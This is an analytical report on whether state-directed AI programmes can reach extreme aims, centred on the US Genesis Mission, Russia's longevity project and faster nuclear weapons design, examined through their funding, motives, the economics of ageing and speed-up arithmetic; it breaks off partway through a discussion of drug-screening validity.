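# Feasibility of state-directed AI programmes for life extension and weapons design

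## What these programmes are and how they are meant to work

Governments have often funded research with a single practical goal, such as building an atomic bomb or landing on the Moon. Some now run programmes of this kind that use artificial intelligence (AI) to reach their goal sooner. In a state-directed programme, a government sets the aim, provides the money and chooses the leaders, but the researchers may work for universities or private companies. An extreme aim is one far beyond anything yet achieved, such as a human lifespan of 150 years or a new class of weapon.

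The main example is the Genesis Mission, which US President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI. It covers subjects ranging from childhood cancer to parts for nuclear weapons. Russia has a national longevity project, a state health programme aimed at ageing and replacing failing organs. Descriptions of its methods include gene therapy, printing living tissue and growing organs in pigs, but not AI, so it is unknown how much the project uses AI, if at all.

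### What "using AI" can mean

In some projects, the product is an AI model. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State have built a foundation model (a large AI model that others can adapt to many tasks) for nuclear and particle physics. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that they used 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's collider.

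Other projects use AI as a research tool to develop something else. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing a fusion device called SPARC, leads a project to build a digital twin of the device, which is a computer model that engineers can use to test ways of running it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the project among the award winners. The project would succeed if SPARC worked better, but it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

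Research can also be labelled "AI" when it would have gone ahead in much the same form without it, and a new label is not evidence of a more capable system. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By October the Department of Energy was presenting its awards as "Super Intelligence" projects, although several still had "AI" in their titles.

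Existing research that has been moved into a new AI programme is harder to judge. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the problems Genesis set out to solve came largely from projects already under way in government laboratories. AI can still be a useful addition to an old project. Whether it is depends on what the team would do differently without it, and officials rarely explain that in announcements. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, told staff at Brookhaven that "AI is a tool" and that some problems do not suit it yet because they lack data or good enough methods. He favours problems where a model keeps improving as researchers make it larger and train it on more data.

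### The stages of a programme

Whatever part AI plays, a programme has to get through the same six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A political wish, advice from scientists, a list of problems | A stated goal, ideally with a measure and a date |
| Money | The goal, a budget request, offers from partners | Funds, staff, equipment and computing time |
| Search for candidates | Data, theory, simulations, AI models | A short list of designs, drugs or materials worth testing |
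| Physical testing | The candidates, laboratories, test sites, animals or patients | Measurements of what works, how well and how safely |
| Production or delivery | A tested design, factories or clinics, official approval | Objects in use, or people treated |
| Public claim | Results from any earlier stage | A statement that outsiders can try to check |

The stages do not always follow the order in the table. Researchers return to the search when a test fails, and a public claim can come at any point. The stages can also be far apart. Under one of the October awards, a team led by the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train AI models, which should eventually help biologists engineer hardier crops. The award pays for data and models, which are part of the search, but somebody would still have to grow the plants, test them in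 fields and get seed to farmers. The stage that limits the pace of the whole process is the bottleneck, and a faster search helps little if the bottleneck is the work in the field.

### The order and the platform

Trump set up Genesis by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission within the Energy Department, while the President's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The department is well suited to the mission because it owns 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of scientific data, and looks after the country's nuclear warheads.

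The plan centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to link the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, federal datasets and AI models. Researchers would train foundation models on the data. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would then explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine work. Robotic laboratories would carry out some of the experiments, and their results could go back into the models.

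The order gave the Secretary 90 days to list the available computers, 120 days to pick the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review the robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one problem. That last duty was "subject to available appropriations", so it applied only as far as Congress had voted the money.

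Some of the obstacles are mundane. The Department of Energy's laboratories run on different networks, and legal limits and security rules make it hard for federal agencies to share even basic datasets, as Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges pointed out in *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The hardware has progressed, with a new supercomputer, Lux, brought online in less than a year, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary.

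### The challenges

The order also called for a list of at least 20 problems of national importance. The Department of Energy published 26 on 12 February 2026, in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). They include fusion power, critical minerals, quantum algorithms, the electricity grid, the clean-up of radioactive waste and several tasks in the nuclear weapons complex.

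Few of them have a measurable end point. The clearest exception in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* concerns nuclear power. The department wants to deploy reactors at least twice as fast, so that a ten-year project would take five years or less, and to cut their operating costs by more than half. The biotechnology goal is to speed up industrial production "by orders of magnitude", with no baseline duration or cost from which to measure the gain. The goal for radioactive waste, a liability that the department puts at $540 billion, is a "significant" reduction.

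IFP's analysts, who support the mission, urged the department to choose fewer problems and set numerical targets for them, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal. Later, in July 2026, the White House added challenges that span several agencies, and by November there were 33 challenges and 20 participating agencies.

The new ones cover both life extension and weapons, but their goals are modest. The White House listed four under a heading about longer, healthier lives: the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, faster drug discovery and better care for veterans. None sets a target for lifespan. The weapons entry is about faster design, testing and certification of components, and proposes no new class of weapon. Only the overall aim of Genesis could be called extreme.

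### Doubling scientific productivity

That aim is to double the productivity of American science within ten years. Gil stated it in testimony to Congress on 10 December 2025, published by the Department of Energy (2025), and officials have since repeated it in slightly different forms. It is not in the executive order, where Trump wrote only of multiplying the return on public investment in research.

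Research productivity is the results of research divided by their cost. Doubling it in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. Gil explained in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) that the goal applies to all American research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year. But the White House has also spoken of doubling research *output*, which is an easier target if budgets grow. If spending rises by 3 per cent a year, it will be 34 per cent higher after ten years, and doubling output would raise productivity by only about 49 per cent.

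Nobody has settled how to measure the output. At a hearing in June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House Science Committee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how the department would do it. Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether one trillion dollars bought two trillion dollars' worth of research progress, according to *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026). The speed of drug discovery is measurable, but it covers only one field, and finding a drug candidate sooner does not by itself produce a medicine. The second suggestion restates the goal without explaining how to measure progress. FedScoop reported that the department was still working out its measures of success, which would range from platform and model capabilities to project management. Those measures would help assess whether the AI works, but would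 provide little information about national productivity.

The choice matters because some outputs are much easier to multiply than others. AI can help scientists write more papers without helping them discover more. The order requires the Secretary to report to the President every year on scientific advances, publications and prototypes, among other things, but it does not require him to compare these with their cost or to publish the report. The right baseline is uncertain too. Girishankar and Borges describe a long period when research spending and the number of researchers have risen faster than results. If productivity would otherwise have kept falling, holding it level would be an achievement, but it would count as failure against a fixed 2025 baseline.

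### The money

Congress provided the first funds in a 2025 budget law. According to IFP, the law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency in charge of nuclear warheads. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for projects to begin building the platform. In March 2026 it offered another $293 million for work on the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions.

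The largest figure dates from 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments". The official page is the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and it has no breakdown of the sum by agency, year or purpose. A partial one appeared in AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics:

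- over $250 million from the Energy Department for research awards;
- over $200 million from the Defense Department for fiscal year 2026, and over $1.3 billion for 2027;
- over $100 million from the space agency NASA, spread over the next few years;
- over $800 million from companies and other partners.

The federal items come to about $1.85 billion. The partners' pledges, which are not federal money, bring the total to about $2.65 billion, still only a little over half of the headline figure. Other agencies may account for the rest. Congress had not yet passed the spending bills for the fiscal year of the biggest item. The Defense Department describes its part as investment in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together, so the share for AI is unknown.

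Partner support is hard to add to a budget because it does not all come as cash. Google, for instance, contributed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. A laboratory can use these for computing but not to pay a technician. By November the department valued the tools and computing pledged by partners at $2.5 billion. Its own awards are smaller. The largest in July, for AI in nuclear energy, was worth $60 million over three years, and 12 more in October totalled $159 million, when the portfolio stood at 297 projects. Even the full $5 billion is only half of one per cent of the trillion dollars the country spends on research each year. Genesis can therefore double the productivity of national research only if researchers far outside the programme use its tools.

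Observers disagree about how much of the money is new. Girishankar and Borges read the order as a plan to redeploy existing resources, and IFP's analysts traced most of the early funding to the department's regular budget. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, called this a "Genesis tax" on other research. Wright replied that the tools serve every field of science, but even if they do, a particular laboratory may still have less money for its experiments. Gil has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds, as Zhang (2026) noted in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. However, in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said that to last, the mission needs a larger research budget from Congress and a law making Genesis permanent.

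### Three senses of "feasible"

A programme like this can be feasible in three senses. Its aim may be possible in principle, meaning that no known fact of nature rules it out. The aim may be achievable by a particular state with the people, money and institutions it has or could get. Or it may be achievable by the stated date. A state that promises a result by a set date needs its programme to be feasible in all three senses.

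Each condition presupposes the one before it, so the chances multiply. To use invented figures, suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that an aim is possible. They give the state a 50 per cent chance of achieving it if it is possible, and a 20 per cent chance of meeting the deadline if it does achieve it. They should then put the chance of success by the deadline at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 per cent. Someone can therefore be nearly certain that an aim is possible and still expect the programme to fail.

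Wright told the same House hearing that his department aims to demonstrate the first "scientifically relevant" quantum computer by 2028. Few physicists doubt that such a machine is possible. It is less clear that the department is the right body to produce it, since American industry leads the field, as IFP's analysts noted. Whether it can be ready by 2028 is a separate question, and a laboratory result that strengthens the case in principle may reveal little about the timing. Equally, a delay until 2031 would not show that the sceptics of 2026 had been right about the physics.

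Much of the argument over Genesis fails to separate these questions. Girishankar and Borges expect AI to accelerate discovery, but they doubt whether the government can hire specialists on federal salaries, pool its data and manage without new funds. Those doubts concern what this state can achieve, so another impressive AI result would not answer them. Wright called the doubling "a reasonable estimate of what could be achievable", which fits any of the three senses. Nobody can test the doubling goal in any of these senses until the department chooses a measure. The target for nuclear reactors, a factor of two, comes closer to being testable, but the department has not said which schedule it means to halve or by what year.

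## Why governments start them

Governments rarely determine whether a programme is feasible before they start it. They start it because powerful people want something from it, and the reasons officials give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Motives matter to outsiders because they determine what would count as success. For example, a weapons programme meant to impress a rival can succeed without producing a usable weapon, and a life-extension programme can succeed in building up a drug industry, if that was its purpose, without extending anyone's life.

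### Fear of a rival's surprise

Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads. In April 2026, he told a House subcommittee that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear adversaries for the first time (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026). He said Russia is developing exotic weapons and China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

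In *Remarks at SW21*, a speech at a symposium on strategic weapons, Williams (2026) worried partly about how long weapons take to develop and produce. Work on one refurbished bomb, the B61-12, began in 2008, and the last one left production in 2024. At that pace, the United States might need more than a decade to respond if a rival fielded something unexpected. A new team at the agency therefore aims to field weapons within five years instead of ten or more, and to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

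AI is one of the tools that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) uses. In June NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight-test vehicle that its laboratories developed with AI and 3D printing to show that the method works. Williams said the agency would spend $600 million on AI this year, but that is only about 2 per cent of its budget.

In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks in September 2026, Williams (2026) argued that the ability to field tailored weapons quickly should discourage rivals from inventing new kinds of nuclear weapon. A rival's new weapon gives it an advantage only until the United States can answer it, so a faster answer gives the rival less reason to pay for the weapon. Williams wrote that the United States is not in an arms race with Russia or China, but is in a "capabilities race" centred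 on advanced science and manufacturing.

The obvious objection is that rivals may speed up too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when preparations for attack and defence look alike. Fast weapons design makes those preparations hard to tell apart. The same computers and factories could be used to answer a Russian surprise or prepare an American one, and Russian planners cannot count designs on a classified computer as they can count missile silos.

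Williams's account of the competition adds to the difficulty. He holds that America is speeding up because its rivals expanded their arsenals, yet he expects those rivals to hold back in response. He also noted in the symposium speech that Russia and China describe their build-ups as reactions to American policy, and replied that "it's the reverse". If each side believes it is only reacting to the other, they can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

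After the Cold War the United States paused its nuclear modernisation for many years, and presidents of both parties tried to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. Williams answers that rivals declined to follow. If he is right, this is evidence against the simplest version of the arms-race theory, but it does not follow that rivals will show restraint if the United States moves faster.

Historical research has not settled whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between states. Of the 28 preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Later researchers, among them Paul Diehl, counted the cases differently and found a much weaker link. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because states arm fastest when they already expect to fight. Most of the disputes also predate nuclear weapons, and the researchers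 measured military spending, which is a poor guide to a contest over how quickly laboratories can design things.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argued in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is cutting corners on safety and risking nuclear instability by hurrying to make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, to solve a problem that elite scientists say does not exist. Their criticism is about production, which takes far more of the agency's money than AI does, and it would apply even if the agency used no AI.

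### Budgets and prestige

In his April testimony, Williams described the threats and then asked for 12 per cent more money than the year before. The agency had been in a weaker position a year earlier, when senators questioned him as the nominee for his post. By then, officials had classed 500 of its employees, about a quarter of the staff, as "nonessential", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Trump’s pick for NNSA administrator testifies before Senate committee*.

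None of this shows that he exaggerates the threat. An agency head would give much the same speech whether he sincerely feared Russia or mainly wanted a bigger budget. It would be more revealing if the agency gave up work the threat did not require. The closest example in the testimony is a lithium plant that Williams sent back for redesign because its cost had grown too much, but the agency still wants the plant.

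Prestige is harder to document as a motive because leaders seldom admit to it. Williams came fairly close when he told the symposium that competence in production is itself a signal to adversaries, and that the two new capabilities would show allies and enemies that America is serious. Because a signal only works if others see it, the agency has a reason to publicise results early.

Russian President Vladimir Putin has used the Future Technologies Forum, an annual science conference, to show off national achievements. In February 2025 he praised the Oreshnik ballistic missile there as a technological marvel, according to the state news agency TASS. He had announced Russia's longevity project at the forum a year earlier. Prestige was probably part of the appeal both times, but he gave other reasons for the longevity project.

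### How the Russian project began

On 14 February 2024 Putin asked his government to prepare a new "national project", one of a series of large state programmes, on modern health technologies. According to TASS, he said its purpose was "technological sovereignty", meaning the ability to manage without foreign technology. He said that national projects can cover the whole chain from basic research to production equipment and staff training. Interfax's *Russia working on creation of cancer vaccines, new-generation immunomodulators* (2024) reports that in the same speech he said Russia had registered 530 domestically developed drugs in 2023 and had begun making some kinds of heart-surgery equipment for the first time.

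This is industrial policy, and a new drug factory would serve it whether or not the drugs slowed ageing. AI had a small place in the plan. Putin's written greeting to the forum, published by TASS, listed AI last among five promising fields, after biomedicine, genetics, genomics and neurotechnology.

Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova gave demographic reasons for the project when she presented it in May. She said that Russia's "demographic trends" had created new challenges for health care, and spoke of slowing cell ageing and lengthening lives, as Reiter, Titov and Panyushkin (2024) reported in *Bridges, Roads, Education -- Immortality! Russia's Newest National Project*.

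Russia does have a demographic problem. Women have about 1.5 children each, and men live to about 68 on average. A source in the drug industry told the exiled news outlet Meduza that many people in Russia do not even reach pension age. Two weeks after the forum, Putin announced another national project, "Long and Active Life", to continue work on heart disease, cancer and diabetes. Its goal is a life expectancy of 78 by 2030, according to *New national projects were announced by Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2024), a notice on a regional government website. Because many Russians die before they are old, the demographic argument supports this project better than it supports printing organs.

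In June the Health Ministry wrote to research institutes asking for proposals on four subjects: the effects of cellular ageing, the brain and senses, the immune system, and bioprinting (printing living tissue). None of the four mentioned AI. Reporters obtained the letter, and two doctors and an academic employee confirmed it. One of the doctors said a national project normally follows meetings with specialists and public discussion, but this time officials "wanted the answers yesterday". The political decision seems to have come before the scientific work to support it.

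It is less certain who gave Putin the idea. The usual answer is Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist who runs the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow. His brother is one of Putin's closest allies. Kovalchuk's interest is documented. He oversees the state genetics programme, in which Putin's elder daughter, Maria Vorontsova, has a prominent role. He has told Russian media that "the ability to repair man will undoubtedly increase", as Bojan Pancevski reported in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

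The claim that Kovalchuk persuaded Putin rests on anonymous sources. One source with Kremlin connections said that he "ran to the president". Two others, quoted in Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?*, named him as a likely lobbyist for the project. In the version that Reiter and colleagues published, three others called him the possible initiator. Both articles come from one joint investigation, so neither confirms the other. The reporters had good reason to hide their sources, who could face prosecution in Russia, but readers cannot tell how close the sources were to the decision. A year later, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* cited Meduza as saying, without qualification, that Kovalchuk had initiated the project.

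Putin's personal interest in life extension is better documented. Sebastian Kurz, then the Austrian chancellor, later recalled that Putin advised him in 2018 to try standing in a freezing chamber for his health. Vladimir Khavinson, a gerontologist whom Putin decorated, said in interviews that he was trying to prolong the life of a leader whose departure would throw Russia into crisis.

On 3 September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both aged 72, discussing how long people might live. A voice speaking Chinese said people might live to 150. News reports usually attribute the remark to Xi, but the Associated Press could not tell whether he said it, according to Arab News' *Xi and Putin heard on hot mic*. Putin spoke of people growing younger and even achieving immortality. Reuters later withdrew its footage because Chinese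 state television had revoked permission to use it.

Putin confirmed the conversation that day and said that Xi had raised the subject. According to The Moscow Times (2025), he told reporters that modern treatments, including organ transplants, gave reason to hope for much longer lives, and he discussed the social and economic effects of an ageing population. The exchange shows that Putin cares about the subject, but it cannot have inspired the project, which he had announced more than 18 months earlier. It is also not evidence of a similar Chinese programme. The figure of 150 was not new to the Kremlin. In the 1930s Stalin praised the physician Oleksandr Bogomolets, who later died at 65, for research suggesting that humans could live that long.

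### What slower ageing would be worth

A project that begins with a leader's fear of death can still be good for the public. The best argument for research on ageing is that old age raises the risk of many diseases at once, so curing one leaves the patient exposed to the rest. Eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, according to estimates cited in *The longevity dividend* by Grzesiak, Kern‐Libera and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for a company that develops longevity drugs. A treatment that slowed ageing itself could delay cancer, heart disease and dementia together.

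The idea that drugs could extend life has some biological support. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened the lives of mice in a careful American testing programme. But nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people.

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates how much people would pay for longer or healthier lives. It starts with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If someone would pay $1,150 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a life is $11.5 million, the average the paper uses for American adults of working age. Its model spreads this value over a person's remaining years, giving more weight to years when the person is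 healthy and has money and leisure to enjoy them, and less to years far in the future. The paper then changes how fast people sicken and die in the model, and calculates how much they would pay for the change.

They named their cases after literary characters. The values are for a 60-year-old American gaining one year.

| Case | What changes | Value of the first extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Struldbrugg | Longer life, with health declining as before | $257,700 |
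| Dorian Gray | Better health, with the same length of life | $536,900 |
| Peter Pan | Slower ageing, which improves both | $378,500 |

The Dorian Gray figure is for a year of healthy life, and the other two are for a year of life expectancy. Americans in the model would pay about twice as much for a healthy year as for an extra year in declining health. A programme that lengthens life without improving health therefore pursues the less valuable gain.

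Slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth an estimated $37.6 trillion to the US population, including people not yet born. Adding ten years would be worth an estimated $366.8 trillion.

Such estimates vary a good deal with their assumptions. A 2013 model put the value of 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues adjusted their own estimate to match it as closely as they could, they got $21 trillion. They attributed the remaining gap to timing, since the older model phased the improvement in and theirs applied it at once. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later paper by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, put the value of one extra year in several countries at 4 to 5 per cent of national income annually. That is close to the American result, which comes to about 3.5 per cent when converted to a yearly sum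 at 2 per cent interest. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because three researchers worked on both. The safest conclusion is that the value is in the trillions of dollars and uncertain by a factor of several.

The trillions also measure what longer, healthier lives are worth to the people living them, not money that a finance ministry could collect. *Silver Linings*, a 2026 report by supporters of ageing research, estimated that slowing ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to American output, according to Fitt Insider (2026).

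Savings on health care may be small, and costs may even rise. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* models a scheme in which doctors regularly measure how fast patients are ageing and treat them accordingly. In one scenario, the health system saves up to 131,608 Swiss francs per person over 40 years, while the patient gains health and survival worth about 3.2 million francs. Under cautious assumptions, the cost of the tests alone can cancel out the saving.

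Pensions are another cost. Gavin Haynes argued in UnHerd (2024) that the early deaths of Russian men have helped keep the state's debts low, and that much longer lives would drain its budget. The effect on the budget depends on whether people also work longer. Data from 41 countries in the IMF's *Sustaining Growth in an Aging World* (2025) show that 70-year-olds in 2022 did as well on cognitive tests as 53-year-olds had in 2000. A decade's improvement in health went with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the likelihood that someone over 50 was still in the workforce. These gains came without any anti-ageing drug, so a government worried about its workforce has less extreme options.

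### The long-shot calculation

Supporters of an extreme aim often concede that it will probably fail, but argue that success would be valuable enough to justify trying. They multiply the probability of success by the value of success and subtract the cost. For example, a programme might cost $1 billion and, if it succeeded, add one year to American life expectancy, worth $37.6 trillion.

| Chance of success | Expected benefit | After subtracting the cost |
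|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $37.6 billion | +$36.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3.76 billion | +$2.76 billion |
| 1 in 37,600 | $1 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.38 billion | −$0.62 billion |

On these figures, the programme is worthwhile even if its chance of success is only 1 in 10,000. This is a strong argument for spending some money on ageing research, especially since the US National Institutes of Health allocate only 0.56 per cent of their budget to the biology of ageing, according to *Silver Linings*.

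The case for starting is strongest for small programmes, because a government can stop if the early results are bad. In the worst row of the table, a $1 billion programme has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success and an expected benefit of $376 million. Suppose researchers first spent $20 million looking for a promising lead, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding one, and spent the $1 billion only if they did. The large project would then have a 1-in-100 chance of success. The overall chance and expected benefit would be unchanged, but the expected cost would fall to $21 million, well below the expected benefit. A leader who announces the full programme at the start, with a deadline, gives up most of this advantage.

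The weak point in this calculation is the probability, because nobody has a record of past attempts to slow human ageing that could show whether the chance of success is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the decision depends on the difference. Supporters can always pick a number that looks modest and still makes the result positive. The benefit in the table is also too high, because it assumes that everyone gets the treatment at once and free of charge. Treating about 340 million Americans at $100,000 each would cost $34 trillion, nearly the whole value of the extra year.

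A programme is worth less if other researchers would have found the same treatment without it. If they would have found it a year later, the programme has gained only one year's use of the treatment, worth about $750 billion at 2 per cent interest. That is a fiftieth of the treatment's full value, and the programme would need a chance of success of about 1 in 750 to break even.

A programme should do better than break even, because the money could be spent on something else. A package of measures against chronic disease in poorer countries would return about $19 for every dollar, according to a study cited in *Economic effects of healthy ageing*. To match that, the $1 billion programme would need about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The comparison is rough, because economists tend to put a lower money value on lives in poorer countries, but correcting for this would make the alternative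 look even better. Russia's project, at a reported $26 billion, would need about a 1 in 1,400 chance just to break even, assuming success were worth as much to Russia as to the United States. It would be worth far less, because Russia is poorer and has less than half the population. However, some of the money will pay for ordinary medicine, which has value even if the work on ageing fails.

A successful weapons programme may not benefit the country that runs it. Fast design could be very valuable if it deters a rival, but if it provokes one, both countries could end up worse off. In that case, a higher chance of success would make the programme a worse investment.

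Finally, the benefit reaches trillions of dollars only if a whole population is treated. Scott and colleagues valued one year of slower ageing at about $380,000 for an 80-year-old, and nearly the same for a 60-year-old. If only a leader and 1,000 associates in that age range received the treatment, the benefit would be about $380 million, so a $1 billion programme would cost more than it was worth even if it were certain to work. The leader may still want it, since he would get the extra year and taxpayers would pay for it. There is no evidence that Russia plans to restrict its treatments in this way, and the official aim is to save 175,000 lives by 2030. But supplying replacement organs to millions of people would be much harder than supplying a cheap pill.

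## What AI speeds up and what limits the gain

AI could make a project that is unlikely to succeed more attractive by speeding it up, lowering its cost or improving its chances. These gains are easy to confuse. A tool that finds possible drugs a hundred times faster may hardly shorten a project that spends most of its time on trials, while a slower tool that picks better drugs could save years.

### How researchers use AI

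AI is often used to propose molecules, materials or designs that might be worth testing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Finding one structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), whereas AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predictions for free. Newer systems start from a question in plain language. In the otherwise sceptical *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman acknowledges that Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, suggested a treatment for a common cause of blindness after a few hours of reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months.

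AI can also stand in for a slow physics simulation. Researchers run the simulation many times with different inputs, then train a model, called an emulator, on the results. The emulator can estimate the result for a new input in a fraction of the time. It is reliable only for inputs fairly close to those in its training data, so careful researchers rerun the full simulation on the most promising designs. Biologists want something similar for living cells. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models meant to predict how a cell will respond to a drug without a laboratory experiment. Nobody has a complete simulation of a cell, so researchers have to train these models on experimental data.

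AI is probably used more widely for reading archives and writing code than for more glamorous work. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its Gemini model went through 200,000 papers and extracted data from the relevant ones within a day. Genesis includes a plan to digitise old nuclear records. Analysts at IFP warn that many of Genesis's challenges will need purpose-built models because general-purpose chatbots will not be enough.

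The most ambitious arrangement, planned for the Genesis platform, has AI agents and robotic laboratories working in a loop. The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest laboratory is building a facility of this kind with the company Ginkgo Bioworks to study microbes that live without oxygen. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) considers this a different kind of use from AlphaFold's, because the AI takes over part of the researcher's role instead of solving a problem the researcher has defined.

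Scientists' everyday use of AI is more modest. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose AI affects a share *p* of the time a project takes, and makes that part *s* times faster. The rest of the project, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, while the affected part shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s*. Adding the two gives the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The overall speed-up is the old duration divided by the new:

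S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computing.

Take a 12-year project in which AI makes 40 per cent of the work ten times faster. The unaffected part still takes 7.2 years and the affected part falls from 4.8 years to about half a year, so the project takes about 7.7 years. The overall speed-up is 1.56. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 7.2 years. A larger share makes far more difference than a faster tool:

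| Speed-up of the affected part | Project length if AI affects 40% | Project length if AI affects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 times | 7.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 times | 7.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Unlimited | 7.2 years | 1.2 years |

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI takes over all mental work, about a third of the economy, at unlimited speed. Output rises by only 50 per cent because the other two thirds limit the gain. The formula gives the same result when *p* is one third.

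It also provides a quick test of official targets. To halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors, the Department of Energy's tools would have to speed up work that takes more than half of that time, or make work that takes exactly half of it instantaneous. Faster design alone would not be enough if licensing and construction took most of the time. The department has not published a breakdown by stage for Genesis projects, so outsiders cannot calculate *p*. For Russia's longevity project, *p* could be close to zero.

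The formula simplifies real projects. When stages overlap, only those that determine the finishing date count towards *p*. AI can also create work, since somebody has to check its output. And *p* can grow if a simulation becomes good enough to replace an experiment, or a robot takes over a technician's job, because work then moves from the unaffected part of the project to the affected part.

### Better candidates and fewer failures

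The main objection to the formula is that it assumes the project needs as many tests as before. If AI picks better candidates, fewer expensive tests will fail.

A hypothetical programme spends one year finding each candidate and five years testing it, and tries one at a time until one works. If 10 per cent of candidates succeed, it will need to try ten on average, which takes 60 years. Making the search ten times faster reduces the average to 51 years. Raising the success rate to 20 per cent at the original speed reduces it to 30 years.

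Most programmes would test several candidates at once rather than wait that long, so much of the gain would be money saved. At $100 million a test, the average cost of one success would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. If a programme could afford only ten tests, its chance of at least one success would rise from 65 to 89 per cent. These percentages hold only if the candidates succeed or fail independently. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, they will probably fail together.

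Agrawal and colleagues' own model allows for this kind of gain. It treats scientific productivity as the product of four numbers, one each for choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Doubling any one of them doubles the total, without the ceiling in the speed-up formula. This assumption is less reasonable for speed, but it is reasonable for quality because twice as many good candidates can produce twice as many successes even if each test takes just as long.

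Whether AI can raise the success rate depends partly on the tests available for choosing candidates. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 while research tools improved. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods allowed a chemist to make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

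Their answer centres on predictive validity, which is how well a candidate's ranking in an early test matches its ranking on the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients. They measure it with a correlation coefficient, where 0 means the test is no guide and 1 means it ranks the candidates perfectly. In their model, a company screens many candidates and keeps the highest scorers. Screening more candidates lets the company be more selective, but when the test is poor, many of the top scorers do well on the test without doing well on the outcome that matters.

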